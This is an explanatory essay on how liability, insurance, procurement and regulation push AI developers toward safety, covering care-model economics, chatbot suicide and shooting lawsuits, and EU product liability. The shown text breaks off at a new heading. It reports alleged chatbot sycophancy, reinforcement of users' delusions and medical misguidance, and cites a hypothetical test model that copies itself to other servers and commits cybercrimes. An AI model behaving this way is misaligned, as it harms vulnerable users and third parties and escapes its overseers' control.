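# Liability, Insurance, Procurement and Regulation as Sources of AI Safety Requirements

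## Harms that customers pay to avoid and harms that fall on others

Some of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do falls on the businesses, governments and individuals that buy them, as when a chatbot gives its user bad advice. Buyers can respond by paying less or switching to a competitor. Other harm falls on people who bought nothing. A model may reproduce a writer's work without permission, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) may break into the servers of a company that never dealt with the agent's developer. Economists call these harms externalities, meaning costs of an activity that fall on people who are neither its sellers nor its buyers. Internalising an externality means making whoever causes the cost bear it, so that they take it into account in their decisions.

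Lawsuits, insurance, purchase contracts and regulation can all turn a harm into a product requirement, meaning a property or practice that a developer must provide to sell, insure, contract for or lawfully release a system. How much they add depends on how much safety developers would supply anyway to keep their customers.

### The care model

The usual starting point is the care level, which is how much an actor spends on precautions for a given amount of activity. Write x for that spending, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h for the size of the harm. More spending lowers the probability, though each further dollar lowers it by less. The total cost to society is

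x + p(x)h

and the efficient care level is the x that makes this sum smallest. Below it, society is passing up precautions that would save more than they cost. Above it, the money would do more good elsewhere.

A developer does the same sum with its own costs. If it bears only a share s of the harm, it minimises

x + s·p(x)h

When s is 1, the developer and society want the same x. When s is 0, the developer's cheapest choice is to spend nothing on precaution. When s is between 0 and 1, the developer stops spending once a further dollar of precaution would save it less than a dollar. If s is a quarter, a further dollar at that point would still save society about four dollars.

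Take a precaution that costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss to third parties from 0.2% to 0.1%. The expected loss falls from $20 million a year to $10 million, so society gets $10 million of benefit for $5 million. The developer gets s times $10 million. It buys the precaution only if it bears at least half the loss; at a share of 30% it would be paying $5 million to save $3 million. Nobody in this example is reckless or misinformed. (The numbers are invented, and anyone estimating the odds of a rare AI accident will be far less sure of them than this.)

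Compensation normally covers well below the full harm. *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) models firms whose products may injure customers or third parties, and assumes that compensation is incomplete because settlement bargaining is inefficient and statutes may cap awards. Victims may also never learn who hurt them, and a firm may be judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay what it owes.

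### Why sellers protect customers

For harm to customers, s can be close to 1 even if nobody sues. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) sets out the reasoning for an idealised market. If the law never makes the seller pay for injuries, a buyer who knows the expected harm from a product subtracts it from the price she will pay, so the seller loses that amount on every unit. If the law makes the seller pay in full, the buyer stops subtracting and the price rises, but the seller pays the same amount out as damages. Under either rule, the seller does best by minimising production cost plus expected harm, which is also best for society. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) shows that the same result holds for a competitive industry and for a monopolist, which sells too little but makes each unit as safe as it should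 be.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give a simpler example. If a $25 chainsaw guard saves the owner $100 in accident losses, and buyers understand this, the manufacturer will fit the guard because buyers will gladly pay the extra $25. But the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* points out that buyers in a competitive market pay the full cost of any added safety through the price, so they gain only when they value the improvement at more than that cost.

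There is some evidence that buyers behave this way. Polinsky and Shavell report that Tylenol's share of its market fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died in 1982 from contaminated capsules, that the juice maker Odwalla lost 90% of its sales after an *E. coli* outbreak in 1996, and that Audi's American sales dropped by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. Volvo has been able to charge a premium for safety. These cases involve scandals and a famous brand, where buyers were most likely to react. Buyers also react to the risks they believe in, which may not be the real ones. In the Audi case, a government study later blamed the drivers.

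Polinsky and Shavell argue that for widely sold products, liability to customers may not be worth its cost. Legal expenses exceed a dollar for each dollar that victims receive, and liability had not measurably improved the safety of the several widely sold products that researchers had studied. They acknowledge that this conclusion is contentious. The argument applies only to customers, and they treat harm to strangers differently. A pizzeria whose food poisons diners loses business, but people will probably keep ordering its pizza if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to $23.6 billion in the next. Quarterly revenue also depends on other things, such as the oil price, so this shows only that demand did not visibly collapse after the spill.

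Harm to strangers distorts how much sellers sell as well as how much care they take. If the price of a pizza doesn't include the cost of injuries to pedestrians, customers buy more pizza from dangerous sellers than they would if they had to cover that cost. For both reasons, Polinsky and Shavell find the case for liability stronger when the victims are strangers than when they are customers.

### Four kinds of accident

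*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) applies this literature to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Trout separates product accidents, whose victims are customers, from non-product accidents, whose victims are third parties with no contract with the developer. He classifies both by the size and frequency of the loss, and calls a rare accident catastrophic when it costs more than $100 million. Other authors and statutes use different thresholds. The AI examples below are his hypotheticals.

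| | Product accident | Non-product accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A user follows a model's faulty advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces a third party's copyrighted material |
| **Large and rare (over $100 million)** | A coding agent that one firm buys from another introduces a bug into a core technology platform, causing widespread shutdowns and delays | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

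Customers' spending mostly gives developers a reason to prevent the harms in the left-hand column. Liability has to provide much more of the incentive to prevent those on the right. The lower right-hand cell covers harms to people outside the transaction from events so rare that a developer may go years without any reminder of them. Trout leaves deliberate attacks and misuse out of the table because his subject is insurance, and nobody can insure their own crimes. The care model still covers misuse to the extent that a developer's safeguards change a criminal's chance of success.

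The distinction between the columns is less clear than the table suggests. In the coding-agent example, the buyer is the developer's customer, but the people stranded by the shutdown are mostly the buyer's own customers, who have no dealings with the developer. Daughety and Reinganum similarly note in their 2010 survey that it is unclear whether a smoker's family, who breathe the smoke at home, should count as third parties.

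This matters for AI because much of it reaches the public through deployers, businesses that use a developer's model in their own products or operations. If a bank's AI system injures the bank's clients, and the law makes the bank pay, the bank has a reason to demand a safer model and to pay extra for it, so the harm to clients affects the terms of the sale. This incentive is limited by how much the deployer can pay. Daughety and Reinganum cite a result that, litigation costs aside, care is efficient when the seller bears whatever part of the third-party harm exceeds its customer's wealth.

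### Where customer pressure fails

Customers' willingness to pay for safety motivates sellers only if buyers can observe it, as they can with a chainsaw's guard. If buyers cannot observe care and the law imposes no liability, Daughety and Reinganum note, a seller will invest nothing in safety, and sensible buyers will expect this. Harms can also go unnoticed after the sale. Polinsky and Shavell list losses that are small, infrequent, hard to trace to a product, slow to appear, or concealed.

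Customers can see some of the risks of AI systems but not others. Trout thinks the everyday reliability of consumer chatbots is fairly visible, since public benchmarks measure how often models "hallucinate" (present fabricated claims as fact) and reviewers write at length about bad code. How a developer collects and uses data is much harder for users to see. A business that builds a model deep into its operations may also be unable to judge what could go wrong, because the systems are complex and change quickly. In these cases, liability or some credible outside check on quality is useful even when the victim is a customer.

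Competition can reduce safety even when every buyer can see how safe a product is and would pay for more safety, because most of the cost of safety research comes up front and does not grow with sales. Suppose a research programme costs $50 million and makes the product worth $1 more to each user. A firm with 100 million users will fund it, but five firms with 20 million users each will not, since each would gain only $20 million. If rivals can copy the results, the firm that paid for them keeps even less of the benefit.

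Trout expects this problem to be serious in AI because research findings are ideas, which spread easily. He distinguishes refinements of established methods, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, from exploratory work on questions like how to get useful output safely from a system that its developer does not trust. Developers have done a lot of the refinement, which also improves their products, but he suspects that too little exploratory work is being done. There is little direct evidence on how competition affects the care firms take to avoid harming third parties. One study that Trout cites found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

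When products are close substitutes, competition may also lead firms to spend more on safety than it is worth, in order to take customers from each other. Daughety and Reinganum find that a firm free of liability would choose more safety than is efficient for a given level of output if each extra unit a customer uses adds more harm than the last, as may happen with online privacy. So a product accident does not always mean that the developer spent too little on safety.

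Harm to third parties can sometimes hurt a firm's business too. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry faced a public and regulatory backlash, and its operators concluded that they were "hostages of each other". A disaster that harmed third parties could cause a similar backlash against AI companies. In the care model, this raises s above zero but not to 1, because the careless firm's competitors share the loss of trust and each firm can hope to free-ride on the others' caution.

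Trout applies this reasoning to the frontier AI industry. A company that solved hallucination would win customers from its rivals, so developers have a strong reason to work on it, but reducing the chance of a rare catastrophe gives no such reliable advantage. As signs that developers neglect catastrophic risks, he cites press reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. None of this measures what developers spend on either kind of risk, and the survey records opinion, so the theory supports his conclusion better than this evidence does. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company,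 which has a commercial interest in the idea that AI needs insuring, though he states that it did not fund the research.

### Four mechanisms and the chain they must complete

Tort lawsuits let victims claim compensation from whoever wrongfully injured them, which gives potential defendants a reason to prevent injuries. Insurers can refuse cover, charge more for it or attach conditions, which pushes developers to take care before anything goes wrong. Buyers, especially large ones such as governments, can write safety terms into the contracts that developers depend on for revenue. Regulators can require precautions by law and penalise developers who don't take them.

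For liability, insurance, procurement or regulation to change an AI system, four things have to happen. Someone must notice or foresee the harm. Someone must trace it to a party who could have prevented it. Someone must then charge that party for the harm or make preventing it a condition of doing business. Finally, the party must change the system rather than just pay, fight the claim or rewrite its terms of service.

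Where the mechanism works by charging for harm, s depends largely on the first three steps, and the losses at each step compound. Suppose victims notice 80% of the harm, trace 80% of what they notice, and recover compensation for 80% of what they trace. The developer then bears about 51% of the total, just enough for it to buy the $5 million precaution in the earlier example. If each rate is 70% instead, the developer bears about 34% and does not buy the precaution.

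When a precaution is a condition of business, by contrast, the developer weighs its cost against what it would lose by refusing. If a contract will bring in $20 million of profit and requires the $5 million precaution, the developer will take the precaution even if it would never have paid any of the third-party loss. This works only if the other party to the contract asks for the precaution and checks that the developer took it.

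## Tort lawsuits: from an injury to a design change

To win a tort lawsuit over an AI system, an injured person must prove more than that the system played some part in the injury. A negligence claim, for example, requires proof of duty, breach, causation and damages. The case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot ChatGPT, illustrates these elements. His parents sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

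Duty is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the victim, and a company normally owes one to the people who use its products. Breach means falling short of that care, for example by releasing a model without a safeguard that a reasonable developer would have included. In a product liability claim, the parents must prove a defect in the product instead of a breach by the company. Causation requires that the death would not have happened without the breach or defect, and that it was foreseeable enough for a court to hold the company responsible. Damages are the losses that a court can measure in money, such as funeral costs.

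OpenAI disputes causation. In November 2025 it told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times's *From murders to suicides*. A guide for defence lawyers on Mondaq predicts that causation will decide many chatbot cases. Claimants will need experts to tie a specific feature to a specific harm, because evidence that a product is risky in general does not establish that it hurt a particular person.

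Statistics alone may not let a family prove causation, even if a design flaw does kill people. Suppose that 10 users would have died by suicide anyway in a given year, and that a flaw raises the number to 15. In a civil court, a family must show that the flaw more likely than not caused the death. With only these figures, each of the 15 families could show a 33% chance that it did, so all of them would lose and the developer would pay for none of the five extra deaths. Such figures would favour a family only if the flaw more than doubled the number of deaths. Chat logs help because they record what the chatbot told each user.

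### Negligence, defective products and dangerous activities

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, times the loss, L. Skipping the precaution is negligent if B is less than PL. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, it is more useful to compare B with the reduction in PL. This comparison applies the care model to one precaution at a time. The $5 million precaution from the earlier example lowers expected losses by $10 million a year, so a developer that skips it is negligent under this test.

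Even with the precaution, the system is expected to cause $10 million a year in losses. The developer owes nothing for them under negligence but owes all of them under strict liability, which means paying for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Suppose the system earns $12 million a year before any of these costs. Under negligence, the developer pays for the precaution and keeps $7 million, while strangers bear the $10 million in losses. Under strict liability, it would lose $3 million a year, so it does better not to release the system.

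Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no outsider knows about. In a negligence case, the claimant has to identify what the developer should have done, which is hard when the relevant research does not exist yet or only the developer has it.

American courts apply a softer version of strict liability to product design. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Courts applying this test weigh the alternative's costs and benefits, much as they do in a negligence case. California law favors claimants more. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant in California can win by showing that a product was less safe than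 an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The strictest rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A court applies it when an activity is not in common use and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even if everyone takes reasonable care. It is hard to argue that chatbots are not in common use, since ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025. The rule might better fit something few organisations do, such as testing an agent with strong hacking abilities on a system connected to the internet. The claimant would still have to persuade a judge that reasonable care could not make the test safe.

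| Ground of liability | What the claimant proves, besides causation and loss | What it pushes a developer to do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | The developer owed a duty and left out a reasonable precaution | Test for foreseeable harms, act on warnings, add safeguards that are worth their cost | Harm that remains after reasonable care |
| **Defective design** | The product was less safe than consumers expect, or a reasonable safer design existed | Compare the design with safer ones before release | Services, and risks for which nobody can show a safer design |
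| **Failure to warn** | The developer did not disclose a risk that it knew of or should have known of | Tell users about the risk clearly and at the right moment | Strangers who never see the warning |
| **Abnormally dangerous activity** | The activity is uncommon and highly risky even with care | Pay for the resulting physical harm, or do less of the activity | Widely used products |

Of these, a claim based on an alternative design leads most directly to a product requirement, because the claimant has to name a safer design. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) warns that this test may not suit language models well, since nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. But the safer design could leave the model unchanged and add a filter on its outputs, an age check or a rule that ends certain conversations.

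The Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly coached her off her medication, make a similar argument. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they point to OpenAI's published rules for its models. Those rules treat refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a limit that users cannot override, and give the guidance on medical advice lower authority.

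This comparison is good evidence that OpenAI can build hard limits. It is weaker evidence that a hard limit would work as well for these harms, because software can check text against known works, but recognising a suicidal user takes judgement. A model that refused every conversation about suicide or medication would also turn away people it might have helped, and a court would have to count that against the alternative design.

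### What courts have decided about chatbots

Most rulings so far concern whether, where and when a case may proceed. When a defendant moves to dismiss a claim at the pleading stage, the judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would justify liability. A claimant who survives the motion has not proved anything yet, but gains access to the defendant's internal documents and some bargaining power.

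The first important ruling of this kind came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who used Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. Loughran and Jones, of the risk-analysis firm Moody's, explain in *Artificial intelligence on trial* that the federal court in Florida rejected the company's argument that a chatbot is a service to which product liability cannot apply. Garcia's complaint concerned features of the app, such as missing age verification, not the ideas its characters expressed. National Law Review reads the ruling as a decision that the chatbot was a product, while the guide on Mondaq treats the question as still open. The judge decided only whether Garcia's allegations could go forward.

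The court also kept Google in the case as a possible maker of a component part, because Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying language model and supplied computing infrastructure. If other courts follow, a developer could owe damages for harm caused through a deployer's product. In January 2026, news broke that Character Technologies, its founders and Google were settling several such cases, according to *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026). Garcia's case ended without a jury trial or a ruling on the merits. A settlement costs the defendant money, which may be enough to change its behaviour, but it produces no finding on defect or causation that later plaintiffs can use.

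California's state courts are handling many of the suits filed there against OpenAI in a joint proceeding called JCCP 5431. In his *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court grouped 12 cases on 3 February 2026 and paused them until a coordination trial judge took over. Raine was among them, although the family had opposed coordination. The order covers how the courts should manage the cases, not whether ChatGPT is defective.

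Seven of the 12 cases were filed on 6 November 2025. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025) describes the claimants as families of people who died by suicide and survivors of delusions, some of whom suffered involuntary commitment or debt. They allege that OpenAI built its GPT-4o model to foster dependence through persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with and flatter users. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts five wrongful-death cases among the eight that the lawyers first asked to have coordinated. Four of the eight include claims of negligence per se, in which violating a protective statute counts as a breach of the duty of care. The statute here is California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and applying it to a company whose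 software produced the words is a stretch.

The number of suits has grown quickly. Frances and Pierre (2026) knew of at least 10 against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025. By the start of September 2026, National Public Radio had counted more than 40 against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users (WYSO, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

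### Victims who never used the chatbot

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and that case later joined JCCP 5431. His estate sued in federal court. In the earlier table's terms, his death would be a product accident and hers a non-product accident.

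OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case over Soelberg's suicide because the case over his mother's death covered the same events. Legal Newsline reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. The ruling is procedural, but it means that proving a defect endangers users may not be enough to establish liability for harm to people who weren't using the product.

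Strangers who sue must also show that the company owed them a duty. American law does not usually require anyone to control another person's conduct or warn its potential victims unless a special relationship exists. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Several shooting cases test whether a chatbot company has a similar duty.

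The largest group of lawsuits concerns Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people at home and at a school in February 2026. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and the shooter opened another. Seven victims' families sued in April, and 30 more claimants sued in September. WYSO reports that the newer claimants accuse OpenAI's public relations executives of overruling a safety team that wanted to contact the police. OpenAI denies this.

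OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The choice of court could affect the size of any award, because Canada has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978. In November OpenAI addressed its legal duty and told the court that it should not have to meet the standard set for psychotherapists (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

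The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, rely less on what OpenAI actually knew. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" in the accused gunman's questions or was never designed to be capable of recognising the threat. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 it also argued that a chatbot is not liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026). By 25 November it was asking the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

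A stalking case against OpenAI includes stronger allegations about what the company knew than either group of cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* describes the claims of a woman whose former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports about her. She says that OpenAI's systems flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, that an employee restored his account the next day, and that OpenAI did nothing after she wrote to the company. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, the theory used against someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. If she proves these allegations, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

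Liability that depends on what a developer knew can discourage monitoring. The Tumbler Ridge and stalking claimants can point to flagged accounts because OpenAI was looking for dangerous users. A developer that monitored less would know less, and so might owe less in damages. Courts could remove that advantage by requiring reasonable monitoring, but companies would then have a reason to report many harmless users to the police, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

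Courts may also limit liability for indirect harms. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google and other social media companies over children's mental health, as Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reported. The districts' claims were less directly connected to the alleged harm than the children's own claims. A hospital or city suing to recover the cost of an AI-assisted attack could face the same objection.

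### States as claimants

Governments can bring claims that do not depend on one victim's medical history. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) describes ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. Eight more states filed suits on 14 October, so nine state courts now face many of the same questions, as Bernard and Hendrix note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

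The eight states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. To win on deception, a state generally has to show that the company's statements were misleading, and doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. This makes the claim easier to prove, but the resulting requirement is looser because a company can stop deceiving people either by making a safer product or by promising less. The suits also mention agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so the suits cover some harms to people who never used ChatGPT.

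### Defences and the social media verdict

If courts accept OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software based service", strict product liability will not apply in these cases. Service providers can still be liable for negligence, so National Law Review overstates the effect when it calls that outcome dispositive. But claimants would lose the easier ways to prove a defect and would have to show that OpenAI behaved unreasonably.

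Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online companies from liability as the publisher of information that others provided. In *Patterson v. Meta*, a New York appeals court used it to block claims by victims of a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, who blamed the algorithms that recommended violent content to the gunman. Loughran and Jones observe that AI companies have mostly not raised this defence, probably because their own systems write the disputed text. A company whose AI system only selected and passed on other people's posts would have a better claim to protection.

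The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, may matter more. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote. The judge in *Garcia* let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech. Some claims would survive even if the output were protected. A rule against certain answers looks like a restriction on speech, whereas a requirement to verify ages looks more like ordinary product regulation. A safeguard that makes a model refuse certain topics is hard to classify as either.

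The closest trial precedent is a social media case. In 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded her millions of dollars. On 9 June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. According to a commentary on Mondaq, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the claimant "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". She rejected the First Amendment defence on similar grounds. For AI claimants, the case shows that a jury can separate design from content and accept that a design caused psychological harm.

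The verdict does not settle the chatbot cases. Meta expects an appeals court to reverse it, and appeals courts have not yet answered the main constitutional questions. Design and content are also harder to separate in a chatbot, where the alleged defect is often the model's output. The verdict gives little help to the Tumbler Ridge families, because the claimant had used the platforms herself. Other courts may also refuse claims for purely psychological harm. In December 2025 a federal judge dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability.

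Arguments over causation in social media lawsuits can become personal. Ahead of further trials, the companies and the teenagers suing them have disputed whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Some families with valid claims may settle or decide not to sue to avoid that kind of scrutiny.

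### Whether the lawsuits changed the products

OpenAI and Character Technologies both added safeguards soon after families sued them. In each case, the companies were also under pressure from elsewhere.

| Change to the product | Related lawsuits | Other pressures at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Character.AI announces new limits for minors and suicide-prevention messages | *Garcia*, filed the same week | National press coverage of the death |
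| 26 August 2025: OpenAI publishes plans for handling users in crisis | *Raine*, filed the same day | A letter from 44 attorneys general to AI companies the day before; press coverage |
| 29 September 2025: OpenAI launches parental controls | *Raine*, five weeks earlier | Federal Trade Commission inquiry into seven companies; Senate hearing |
| 29 October 2025: Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s | Three more suits in mid-September | California's companion-chatbot law, signed on 13 October; a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors, introduced on 28 October |
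| 13 February 2026: OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Seven suits in November; coordination order on 3 February | Newer models had been the default since August 2025 |

The best evidence that litigation has an effect is how quickly the companies responded to *Garcia* and *Raine*. But a company cannot design a safeguard in a day, so OpenAI must have been considering at least some of its plans before the Raines filed. The suit also brought press coverage, and coverage of a dramatic complaint may influence a company more than the damages it might have to pay. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation", though a defendant has obvious reasons to take that position.

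Meta was not a defendant in the early chatbot suicide cases, but in August 2025 it said it would train its chatbots to stop discussing self-harm with teenagers. Two weeks earlier, Reuters had published an investigation into Meta's chatbot rules, which prompted a senator to open an inquiry. This suggests that press and political pressure can produce this kind of safeguard without a chatbot lawsuit, although Meta was already fighting many suits over its social media platforms and may have feared more.

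State officials also put pressure on chatbot companies. Texas investigated chatbots aimed at children in 2025, and Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026. Faegre Drinker (2025) counted only a handful of states with chatbot laws by November 2025, but companies can also respond to laws they expect.

The history of GPT-4o suggests that liability may have pushed OpenAI towards a change that many customers opposed. When OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025, before the Raines sued, many users complained that they missed its warmth, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. The families' lawyers blame the same agreeable manner for their clients' injuries. Customers who value a trait that endangers a minority of them will not pay a developer to remove it. OpenAI finally withdrew the model six months later, when it faced a dozen coordinated lawsuits and had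 better replacements. The public record does not show whether the lawsuits or the replacements mattered more.

Most of these changes protect users, and there is less evidence of changes that protect other people. After the first Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and that it notifies the police when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to others. Altman also apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police. Eight people had died by then, and the failure had become a national scandal in Canada, so the lawsuits were again one influence among several.

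A court could bring about a design change much more directly by issuing an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. The woman in the stalking case wants OpenAI to prevent ChatGPT from reinforcing delusions and from producing clinical-style reports on identifiable people. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, want restrictions on children's access until someone independent has verified that ChatGPT is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If a judge granted either request, OpenAI could not simply pay damages and keep operating ChatGPT as before. But the judge would then have to define a safeguard precisely enough to enforce it, a job more often given to regulators.

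### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union has settled by legislation several questions that American courts are still deciding. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and products marketed earlier stay under the 1985 rules. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. OpenAI's "software based service" argument would therefore be of little help in Europe.

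Liability is strict. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. A developer that controls a model's updates can also be liable for defects an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

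The evidence rules help claimants prove what went wrong inside a complex system. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

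Any individual, including a bystander who never used the product, can claim for death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm. Individuals can also claim for damaged property, unless they used it only for professional purposes, and for destroyed or corrupted data, unless they used it for professional purposes at all. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A European family in a case like Tumbler Ridge would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect helped cause the shooting, but the shooter's crime would not by itself excuse the developer.

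The American dispute over whether a chatbot's harmful output can be a product defect may recur in the EU in a different form. The directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exclude pure information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information too. Claimants would answer that the defect lies in the software that generated the advice, much as Garcia argued in Florida.

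The Product Liability Directive does not let companies claim for their own losses. It also excludes purely financial loss, and injuries such as discrimination or a breach of privacy do not qualify by themselves. A business whose servers were damaged by an AI agent would need another legal basis, as would a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made fault easier to prove in some of these claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. Victims outside the Product Liability Directive must therefore rely on fault rules that differ across the 27 member states, usually without any special help in finding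 out what happened inside the system.

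## When the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

Even under strict liability, no court can collect more than a company has. Suppose a judgment-proof company has assets of A and could cause harm of h. The most it can lose is whichever is smaller, written min(A, h), so in the care model it minimises

x + p(x)·min(A, h)

When h is larger than A, the company's share of the harm is A/h, even if every victim sues and wins.

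A developer with $20 billion in assets might have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $200 billion loss. A precaution that halves this chance lowers society's expected loss by 0.05% of $200 billion, or $100 million a year. The developer can lose only $20 billion, so the precaution saves it just 0.05% of that, or $10 million a year. If the precaution costs $15 million a year, the developer will turn it down, although it would save society almost seven times its cost.

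The table gives the yearly value of halving a 0.1% risk for losses and companies of different sizes.

| Size of the loss | Value to society | Value to a company with $50 million | Value to a company with $20 billion | Value to a company with $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$20 billion** | $10 million | $25,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| **$200 billion** | $100 million | $25,000 | $10 million | $100 million |
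| **$1 trillion** | $500 million | $25,000 | $10 million | $250 million |

The incentive is weaker still for precautions that make an accident smaller without making it less likely. An emergency shutdown system that would cut the $200 billion loss to $100 billion is worth $100 million a year to society, but nothing to the developer with $20 billion, which goes bankrupt either way. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in the magazine Noema that once damages are enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much further they rise.

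### When having little to lose makes care cheaper

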